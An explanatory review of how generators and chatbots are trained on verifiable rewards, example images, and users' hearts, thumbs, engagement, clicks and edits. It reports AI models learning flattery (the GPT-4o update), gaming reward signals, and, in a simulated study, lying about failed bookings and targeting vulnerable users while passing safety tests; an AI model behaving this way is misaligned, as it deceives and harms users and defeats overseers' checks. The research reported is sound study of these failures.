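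Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, avoided learned detectors by training on coloured circles, squares and triangles. Their software places shapes at random and lists statements that are true of the scene, such as "the red circles are left of the blue squares". It then builds a prompt from some of these statements, which guarantees that a correct picture exists. To check an image, a program separates the colours, groups neighbouring pixels into objects, identifies each shape from its outline and tests every statement. For "left of", it compares the average horizontal positions of the two sets of shapes, and gives half the credit if they have half the required separation.

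The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the easier tasks. For comparison, they trained another copy with a reward for lettering alone.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on shapes | Trained on lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape tasks solved | 2.8% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| GenEval | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Lettering | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| ImageReward | 0.93 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| HPSv3 | 7.69 | 8.28 | 7.60 |
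| HPSv2.1 | 0.300 | 0.294 | 0.290 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.52 | 5.48 | 5.48 |

People also preferred the shape-trained generator's images to the original's 71.6% of the time on 160 ordinary prompts, even though the training used no preference data. One likely reason is that the trained generator followed prompts more accurately, and a prompt states part of what its writer wants.

A check covers only what the writer specified. The shape-trained generator drew one vase as a flat, unshaded patch of colour, which met the request, but most people who ask for a vase probably expect it to look solid. Adding a second reward, based on prompts about real objects, restored the shading. People preferred the generator trained on both rewards to one trained on the second alone 58.6% of the time. The limit is clearer with lettering, where near-perfect spelling came with small drops in three of the four preference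 and aesthetic scores in the table.

### Turning good examples into a reward

Some preferences are easier to show than to define. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Fake it till You Make it*, introduced GAN-RM, which makes a reward from a set of good images. It borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The method has five steps:

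1. The developers choose target images. For the main test, the researchers took 500 from JourneyDB, a collection of images made with Midjourney.
2. The generator makes an equal number of ordinary images.
3. A classifier built on CLIP's image encoder learns to output the probability that an image belongs to the target set.
4. The classifier scores more of the generator's images. The researchers add the highest-scoring ones to the targets, with less weight for lower ranks, add low-scoring ones to the ordinary images, and train the classifier again.
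5. The generator makes ten images for each prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring images form a pair, and DPO trains the generator on 20,000 such pairs.

The developers can then repeat the process with images from the improved generator. With equal numbers of target and ordinary images, an ideal classifier's output for an image with a given feature would be

share of targets with the feature / (share of targets + share of ordinary images with it)

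If 60% of target images and 20% of the generator's images have a soft glow, an image with that glow scores 0.75 when judged on the glow alone. The reward therefore depends on anything that distinguishes the two sets, whether or not people like it. Once the generator's images match the targets, every image scores 0.5, so the generator can learn nothing more from the reward.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator, GAN-RM raised the ImageReward score from −0.04 to 0.24, compared with 0.18 for Diffusion-DPO, which was trained on about a million human labels. On the stronger SDXL, GAN-RM raised the score from 0.79 to 0.89, but Diffusion-DPO reached 1.03 and also did better on PickScore, HPS and how well images matched the prompt. Fourteen volunteers preferred the GAN-RM version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the original 74.4% of the time. They did not compare it with Diffusion-DPO.

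The classifier sees only the image, not the prompt, so a picture of the wrong thing can score highly if it looks like the targets. Measured prompt alignment still rose slightly in these tests, perhaps because the target images were also more coherent.

### Training on examples without a classifier

Diffusion-DRO, a method from Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, needs no separate classifier. It compares each example with an image the generator has just made, and measures how much training has improved the generator's denoising of each. The loss is

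max(m, improvement on own image − improvement on example)

The loss falls as the improvement on the example grows relative to the improvement on the generator's own image. The threshold m stops training on pairs that the generator already separates well. For example, suppose m is −0.001 and the improvement is 0.0020 on the example and 0.0005 on the generator's own image. The difference, 0.0005 − 0.0020 = −0.0015, is below m, so the loss stays at −0.001 and this pair causes no further change. Ordinary fine-tuning would only pull the generator towards the example, whereas this loss also pushes it away from its current output.

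The test used 500 examples with Stable Diffusion 1.5. In a user study, people preferred the trained generator to the original 75% of the time, and to a Diffusion-DPO version first fine-tuned on the same examples 57% of the time. But HPSv2 had selected the "expert" examples from generated images in Pick-a-Pic, so human comparisons shaped the training indirectly, even though the method didn't use them itself.

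### Aligning a generator with real photographs

Choosing between two flawed images shows only which one is less bad. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, therefore used professional photographs as the preferred images. They started with 25,096 photographs from HPDv3 and kept the more colourful ones. For each, a program found the most eye-catching region and an older image generator redrew it, usually badly. The original was always treated as better than its damaged copy, so nobody had to label the pairs. The researchers dropped pairs whose two images had similar PickScores, then kept the 512 pairs whose photographs scored highest.

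The first training stage used Diffusion-DRO to move the generator towards the photographs, and the second used Diffusion-DPO to train it to favour each photograph over its damaged copy. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this raised the PickScore from 22.42 to 22.80 and HPSv3 from 10.03 to 12.77. Diffusion-DPO trained on 851,000 human-labelled pairs scored 22.70 and 10.79. The HPSv3 gain may be inflated, because that reward model was trained on the dataset that supplied the photographs.

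Filtering with PickScore also contributed to the gains. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without any filtering, the ImageReward gain shrank from 0.22 to 0.06, though about two-thirds of the HPSv3 gain remained. Photographs can therefore improve a generator by themselves, but some of the reported benefit comes from PickScore, which was trained on human choices.

Eighteen people compared images for 60 prompts, 15 in each of four styles. The photograph-trained generator beat the original generator on 73% of the anime prompts and Diffusion-DPO on 60%. Training on photographs evidently helped with more than photorealism. The result against Diffusion-DPO is weak evidence, though, because 60% is only 9 of 15 prompts.

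Chen and colleagues also found that methods using a reward model, such as Flow-GRPO, gave higher preference scores but more uniform styles. They measured preference by averaging scores from HPSv3 and another reward model, and style with a benchmark's stylisation score, so they didn't directly measure how much variety people noticed. The finding fits the earlier example in which training on a majority taste for vivid colours nearly eliminated muted ones. Further training on photographs after Flow-GRPO raised the preference scores again, and the sample images had more natural light and colour.

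### Stretching a small set of labels

Developers can also collect a few comparisons and have a model produce more. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adapted self-scoring, in which a model judges its own outputs, to image generators. The researchers first trained a generator with Diffusion-DPO on 50,000 human-labelled pairs, about 6% of those in Pick-a-Pic. The tuned generator then made eight images for each new prompt. To score an image, the method added noise to it ten times and measured how much better the tuned generator removed the noise than the original did. The highest- and lowest-scoring images became a new pair. The researchers mixed these new pairs with some of the human ones, trained the generator again and repeated the cycle.

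On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training on the human pairs alone raised the ImageReward score from −0.01 to 0.07. Three rounds of self-ranking raised it to 0.23, above the 0.21 that Diffusion-DPO achieved with about 800,000 human pairs. PickScore reached 21.00, below Diffusion-DPO's 21.07. Self-ranking also helped when it started from the full set of human pairs, raising the ImageReward score from 0.21 to 0.43 in two rounds.

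The generator still needed the human pairs after the first stage. When He and colleagues left them out of the second round, the gains shrank and PickScore fell. Images made from different random starting points began to look alike, and the generator's scores for its preferred images became inflated. Self-ranking can extend the preferences in the original labels to new prompts, but it adds no new evidence of what people want.

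In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) created extra pairs of text answers without writing new ones. Their method, LENS, starts with 1,000 labelled pairs and represents each answer by its embedding, a long list of numbers taken from a language model's last layer. A small network learns to compress each embedding to 16 numbers and reconstruct it, while keeping preferred and rejected answers apart. Adding a little noise to the compressed version and decoding it gives the embedding of a slightly different, imaginary answer. They then pair preferred embeddings with rejected ones and train a small reward model on the enlarged set.

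The new pairs are useful only if the preferred answer would still be better. Tao and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that with high probability

score gap in new pair ≥ score gap in original pair − error from noise − error from reconstruction

These scores come from the best possible reward model of the kind trained in the paper. An original pair with a wide gap will probably keep its order, but a nearly tied pair may not.

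In the test, the reward model chose the best of 16 answers to each prompt, and a separate, stronger reward model scored the winners. Expanding the data eightfold with LENS raised the average score from 1.43 to 2.20. The best method that wrote extra answers as text reached 1.93 and took 18 times as long to generate its data. Adding noise directly to the original embeddings hardly helped, so the gain depended on the learned compression. With only 100 labelled pairs, a fourfold expansion still raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. Because a model produced these scores, they don't show how much people would notice the improvement.

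### Whose taste do the examples express?

All five methods that learn from examples or a few labels depend on people's choices, though some use them only indirectly.

| Method | What the developers supplied | Human choices behind it |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-RM | 500 target images, with no preference labels | Midjourney users made the images, and the researchers chose the set |
| Diffusion-DRO | 500 generated images, with no new labels | HPSv2 picked the images, having learned from a dataset of 798,090 comparisons |
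| Training on photographs | 512 photographs and damaged copies, with no new labels | Photographers and curators chose the pictures; PickScore, trained on 583,747 comparisons, filtered them |
| SAIL | 50,000 human-labelled pairs | People who used the Pick-a-Pic app |
| LENS | 1,000 labelled pairs | The annotators who labelled the original answers |

An example set reflects the taste of whoever made and selected it. Professional photographs show what photographers chose to shoot and curators accepted, which may differ from what someone wants in a birthday card or a diagram. The examples also don't show why they were chosen, so a generator trained on sunset landscapes could learn good composition or a preference for orange images.

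Real images are not necessarily better examples than generated ones. Chen and colleagues applied their two-stage method to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three sets of examples, including popular AI-generated images from the image-sharing website Civitai.

| Examples | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Technical quality (DeQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
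| Professional photographs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Generated images from Pick-a-Pic | 21.26 | 0.67 | 7.85 | 3.68 |
| Popular generated images from Civitai | 21.57 | 0.74 | 8.67 | 4.01 |

The popular generated images did best on every measure. The photographs beat the Pick-a-Pic images only on technical quality. How people selected the examples may matter more than whether they were photographs. But the three preference scores come from reward models that were trained largely on generated images and may favour their look. The user study didn't cover this comparison, so it is unclear whether people would also prefer the Civitai-trained version.

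Wu and colleagues suggest that the same approach could learn one person's taste from examples that person likes, though their experiments used a general preference score. Training on one person's favourite pictures would avoid averaging their taste with other people's, but the generator would still have to infer which features the person liked, such as the lighting or the subject.

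## What do users' reactions and engagement teach a model?

Training on users' reactions teaches a chatbot to get more reactions, which only partly overlaps with being useful. When Meta trained its assistant to earn heart emojis, users left up to 28% more of them, but the assistant's helpfulness score fell and it began saying goodbye too often. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and partly blamed the thumbs-up data in its training. Both companies also measure engagement, such as how often people come back, and use it to help decide which version to release.

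### Turning hearts into a reward

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can react to a reply with a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose this reaction because it was clearly positive, common enough to collect in bulk, and linked to retention. They compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for first-day usage. When the share of replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

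The link between leaving hearts and staying is weak. If 30% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to 31.6%. A difference of ten percentage points is also enormous for a reaction that users give to only about 0.1% of replies. The comparison can't show that better replies made people stay, because enthusiastic people may both leave hearts and return.

Hearts were so rare that a classifier trained on ordinary traffic could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". The researchers therefore built a set of one million replies, 10% of which had hearts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict the probability of a heart from each reply and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, and used this probability as the reward.

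Hearts come from unrelated conversations, so there are no pairs of replies to compare. To see how much this matters, Han and colleagues took an Anthropic dataset of paired replies, threw away one reply from each pair, and trained a classifier on the rest. It predicted annotators' choices only about 3% less accurately than a standard reward model trained on the full pairs. But those annotators had compared two replies to the same prompt, whereas a user who leaves a heart has seen one reply and may be reacting to the whole conversation.

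### What a predicted heart means

Because the training data contained about 100 times as many hearts as real traffic, the classifier's predictions are far too high for real use. The odds of a heart were 1 to 9 in the training data and are about 1 to 999 in real traffic. Dividing 999 by 9 gives the correction:

real odds = predicted odds / 111

This assumes that the researchers picked replies at random within each group, those with hearts and those without.

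| Classifier's prediction | Predicted odds | Chance of a heart in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 7.5% |

The correction matters when developers average the scores or add them to other rewards, though it never changes which of two replies scores higher. Without the correction, going from 10% to 50% adds as much reward as going from 50% to 90%, although the second increase brings about eight times as many extra hearts.

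The table also shows that the classifier is a poor guide to how users will react to a single reply. Even a reply with a prediction of 90% would usually get no heart. Averages over many replies are much more predictable. Han and colleagues had ten versions of Meta's model answer the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95. Before releasing a version, a company could therefore use its average score to check whether users will give it fewer hearts. However, none of the ten versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the result doesn't show that the score stays accurate once a model is trained to raise it.

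Given one reply with a heart and one without, the classifier scored the reply with the heart higher about 85% of the time. The two replies came from different conversations, so the scores may partly reflect how grateful the user was or how friendly the chat was.

### What changed when Meta trained on hearts

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

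| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains amount to about 97 and 280 extra hearts per million replies. For the moderate version, the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to 19%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one user can send many.

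Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. The difference of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version is easier to interpret. For a pair of replies with that gap, the reward model predicts that annotators will choose the baseline's reply 56% of the time.

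Most of the visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The classifier was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so the researchers considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. As a result, the trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the aggressive version overused sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which should still allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation.

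### Engagement with Meta's AI characters

Another Meta team set out to increase engagement itself. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024. For each release, the team ran a seven-day A/B test, typically comparing a random 10% of users on the new version with another 10% on the current one. "Breadth" measured how regularly people used the characters during the week. "Depth" measured how much the people who used them did so, for example by the number of messages they sent.

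The main reward came from annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Nie and colleagues considered these labels easier to control than noisy user data. The last two columns below show how often the reward model trained on the annotators' choices preferred the new version's replies to the previous version's, on prompts from the public and on prompts from internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model prefers new version, public prompts | Same, internal prompts |
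|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52% | 50% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 54% | 59% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 64% | 66% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 67% | 64% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 71% | 44% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 59% | 57% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68% | 57% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 56% | 50% |

The team reports that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but the estimated change in version 8's breadth is slightly negative and too uncertain to show whether breadth rose or fell. Some of the gains also came from new features. Letting users ask a character for pictures raised breadth by 1.7% in a separate test of version 9.

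Version 12 scored very well with the reward model on public prompts but badly on internal ones, and users then engaged with it less deeply. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and decided to keep that model's preference for a new version below 65%. Their results give this limit little support, because versions 11 and 14 exceeded it and were among the most successful. The 27-point gap between version 12's public and internal scores looks like a better warning sign, though one failure is little evidence for it.

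The team also trained models to predict users' reactions, but decided against using them directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- **Delay.** Users often give no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question and save it for the final answer. The reward therefore favours long answers over asking what the user meant.
- **Endings.** Thumbs-up tend to come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The hearts on "bye" messages show the same problem.
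- **Type of conversation.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and requests for pictures. A model can predict reactions by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the reply.
- **Earlier turns.** The predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user already seemed, and too little on the latest reply.

The team kept two predictions, whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would send another message within ten minutes. It used these only as extra scores when choosing replies for the generator to imitate. This limits how far training can optimize for the predicted reactions, although they still influence what the generator learns.

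Even without their reactions, users' conversations were useful as a source of training prompts. Taking prompts from conversations with the latest version instead of earlier ones raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. Engagement also shaped the characters through the A/B tests. Choosing versions by how much people use them is a slow kind of training on engagement, with one decision per release instead of millions of small updates.

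### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that it praised bad ideas. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On April 27, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about a day.

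The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including fresher data, more use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

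Adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can lead a model to favor flattery, even if the main reward doesn't change. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward makes up 10% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.59 to 0.45. If it makes up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.60 to 0.56.

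OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the results of its other tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive results from users. According to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), users in the test were also more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

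The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use. If flattery raised approval during training, it would probably raise approval in the test too. A separate measure, such as whether the model corrects a user's mistake, could have revealed the problem.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to invite some users to try new versions early, and to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when it used feedback.

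It's unclear how much the thumbs data contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs reward. The version it restored also had the problem, judging by CEO Sam Altman's statement that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic.

Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that besides thumbs ratings, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on choices between two replies, which ChatGPT asked users to make millions of times a day. People involved in the training said this helped make the model popular. But early versions trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning.

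Commercial pressure to use these signals continued. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It was less validating, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman called for "better use of user signals" in December. The Hungarian news site PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* that OpenAI was still working on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when warranted in October 2026.

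### Can a chatbot learn to manipulate users for approval?

Before the ChatGPT episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how badly training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could go wrong. Language models played the users and rated replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The researchers trained the Llama model on the replies with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle.

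In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Simulated users tended to react badly when told of an error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. In another scenario, users wanted approval for harmful habits, and the chatbot learned to encourage those habits. Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the chatbot had already been through safety training and had rarely behaved this way before.

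These results partly follow from the design, because the simulated users rewarded the harmful replies. A more informative test made only 2% of the users in the habits scenario respond well to encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. This targeting earns a higher average reward than encouraging everyone, because it wins approval from the 2% without displeasing the other 98%. The model could identify the 2% from background details that portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It also targeted them when the details did not call them gullible.

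Ordinary tests could easily miss this. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety examples improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having an AI judge remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model talked users out of booking instead, which is harder to notice.

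Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder for a model to target than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply. A user may have revealed a great deal in the conversation.

Sharma and colleagues studied real Claude conversations and found signs of severe vulnerability, such as several crises at once, in about one in 300. Fewer than one in 1,000 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. Both shares are well below the 2% in the simulation, and a vulnerable person won't necessarily reward harmful advice. But the riskier conversations got more thumbs-up than average. In a separate test on artificial prompts, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes preferred the riskier reply.

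Among conversations that users had rated, the share with at least a moderate risk appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. The study shows that vulnerable people's approval could reward a model for targeting them, but not that Claude learned to do so. Researchers are still developing ways to detect such targeting, the subject of *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026).

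### Who reacts, and when

Users have an advantage over annotators because they know what they wanted. Users also bring requests that no instruction writer would think of, and their reactions cost the company almost nothing. Even at one heart per 1,000 replies, 100 million replies would produce 100,000 hearts. Thumbs-down ratings help find faults, since OpenAI says they usually mean something went wrong.

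But most users leave no reaction, and those who do may have unusual tastes. Suppose a tenth of users give hearts to 0.8% of the replies they receive and everyone else gives them to 0.02%. The overall rate is then about 0.1%, as at Meta, but that tenth supplies 82% of the hearts. A model trained on these hearts would learn mostly what that group likes, and collecting more of them would not correct this. Han and colleagues' classifier also treated every reply without a heart as a negative example, including replies that users had found useful.

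A few people can also influence the signal on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback, from users with no special access, was enough to make a model spread false information to others. Some dissatisfied users leave no negative reaction. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions and found that some people who noticed sycophancy had stopped conversing with chatbots and used them only for practical tasks. Without these people's reactions to conversations, a larger share of the feedback would come from people who like flattery.

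Engagement data cover people who never press a button, which reduces this problem. But a seven-day test can't detect harm that takes a month to appear. Retention is also hard to turn into a reward. Whether someone returns next week may depend on dozens of replies, a deadline at work or a competitor's new product, so it is very weak evidence about any one reply. Han and colleagues found that long-term signals like this can be much harder to predict than heart reactions.

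Even a perfect measure of retention wouldn't show whether people are glad they came back. An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that returning users show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is often true, but in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, both compulsive and satisfying content lengthen visits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to ChatGPT more.

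A company could learn more by asking a random sample of users, some weeks later, whether their conversations had been worthwhile. The sample could include people who never react on their own, though some would not reply. The answers would be too few and too late to score every output, but they could show whether a version that gets more hearts also leaves people more satisfied.

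## What can be learned from clicks, edits and follow-up messages?

When people click on one ad and ignore another, correct a draft or reject a suggested line of code, they give developers comparisons without rating anything. Companies have used this behavior to train ad-writing models whose ads get more clicks and coding assistants whose suggestions programmers accept more often. But what people do also depends on their situation, such as whether they are already shopping or know something the model doesn't. In a test with simulated edits to hospital summaries, training on all the edits taught models to add unsupported details. Removing the edits that relied on outside knowledge largely prevented this.

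### What each act leaves open

| Act | What the developer can compare | What it may say about the output | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking on an ad | The click rates of two texts | One text was clearer or more appealing | More of its readers were already looking for the product |
| Sending a follow-up message | The first reply and what the user asked for next | The reply had a mistake or left something out | The user thought of a new requirement |
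| Editing a draft | The draft and the edited version | The draft was wrong or badly written | The user had extra information or a personal style |
| Accepting suggested code | Accepted and rejected suggestions | The code was correct and useful | The programmer accepts most suggestions and checks them later |

Doing nothing is ambiguous too, since a doctor who signs a draft without changing it may be satisfied or in a hurry. But acts such as editing or signing a draft are part of the task, so developers can collect them from many more people than the few chatbot users who leave heart reactions.

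### Ads that differ only in their text

Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their ad text. Advertisers can edit the suggestions and choose up to five texts to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used clicks to train AdLlama, a model for this tool. Meta started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that it had already fine-tuned to imitate good ads.

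The training pairs came from advertisers who had written several texts for one ad and let Meta test them with the same picture, title and target audience. The researchers kept English texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, and treated the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) in each pair as the preferred one. This gave them about 7 million pairs for training a Bradley-Terry reward model.

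Keeping the rest of the ad fixed matters because click rates vary for many reasons. Suppose a restaurant's ad gets clicks on 4% of views and an estate agent's gets 1%. A reward model trained on that comparison might learn to favour words about food. If the restaurant instead tries two texts with the same picture and gets click rates of 4.0% and 3.6%, neither the subject nor the picture explains the difference. The comparison is still not fully controlled, because Meta's delivery system may show the two texts to different people within the target audience.

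On new pairs, the reward model picked the text with the higher click rate only about 57% of the time. Some of the errors are probably due to chance variation in the measured click rates. If two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.2% and Facebook shows each one 2,000 times, the worse text will get more clicks in over a third of cases.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how much less reliable click data is when products have few views, using product titles on an Alibaba shopping platform, in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*. A model trained on products with at most 100 views ranked new pairs of titles correctly 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for one trained on products with more than 500. The researchers then ran two identical tests at the same time and halved the weight of any pair that ranked differently in the two tests. This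 raised the share of products for which the generated title got a higher click rate than the human-written one from 56.0% to 58.5%. Giving more weight to pairs with larger gains in click rate raised it to 60.2%.

### What AdLlama's extra clicks are worth

Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama using PPO with the usual drift penalty and a length penalty. After a certain point, the reward kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. To choose which version to release, they used a small number of human labels and a second reward model trained on different data.

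For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the model that only imitated good ads. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for this relative increase of under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, but not more ads. Some of the extra clicks may therefore have come from giving Meta's system more texts to choose from, rather than from better texts.

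Most advertisers care more about sales than clicks. Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases were too rare to give a reliable purchase rate for each text, and they don't report whether purchases rose. The extra clicks are worth as much as earlier ones only if the additional visitors buy as often as the earlier visitors did.

A click is even weaker evidence that an ad helped the reader. The person who clicked wanted to see more, but they may have found what they needed or closed the page at once. An ad for a discount the shop doesn't offer could get many clicks and leave both the reader and the advertiser worse off.

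A newer system from the Chinese search company Baidu includes a check for such promises. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACTOR*, combine a predicted click rate with two rubric scores from AI judges:

reward = 1 × useful knowledge + 2 × agreement with the advertiser's page + 5 × predicted click rate

Each judge gives a score of 0 or 1. Predicted click rates were around 12%, so raising one to 15% would add 0.15 to the reward, while one unsupported claim would subtract 2. The judges also explain what is wrong, and the generator rewrites the text. One draft of an electric piano ad promised free shipping, which the seller's page didn't mention, and the final version left it out.

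Final versions were consistent with the advertiser's page 87% of the time, compared with 80% for the drafts just before them, while their predicted click rate was only slightly lower, at 12.4% instead of 12.5%. In a live test, Baidu's ad revenue rose by 0.74%. The share of descriptions that human graders gave the top grade was also 7 percentage points higher for the new descriptions, which is better evidence of quality for readers than the rise in revenue.

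### Complaints and praise in chat logs

Chatbot users often respond to a poor answer by asking again or pointing out what is wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied these messages in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS users mostly came to compare models, while WildChat users had free access to GPT models and used them for everyday tasks.

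The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand and sorted negative feedback into four types: rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, correcting it, and asking for something it had left out. In longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise.

GPT-4o-mini was used to label more conversations, given each one in full along with some labelled examples. On conversations that had already been labelled completely, it found only 36% of the feedback messages. About 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback, and messages like these would end up in any training set built this way.

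Rewarding every praised reply would reinforce some unsafe behaviour. When Liu and colleagues read examples, they found users praising models for answering requests the models should have refused. Some LMSYS users also praised a model to encourage it to keep breaking its safety rules. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than a random sample. In WildChat, however, they were also the best written on average, so much of the praise there may have been for good answers to demanding requests.

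The researchers then tested whether feedback could improve two small models. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to users' requests, sometimes showing it the complaint that had followed the original answer. They then fine-tuned the small models on these answers. They also tried KTO, which raises the probability of praised replies and lowers that of criticised ones. The table gives the scores for one model, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat.

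| Training | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (longer, harder requests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticised replies | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers where users had complained, written without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
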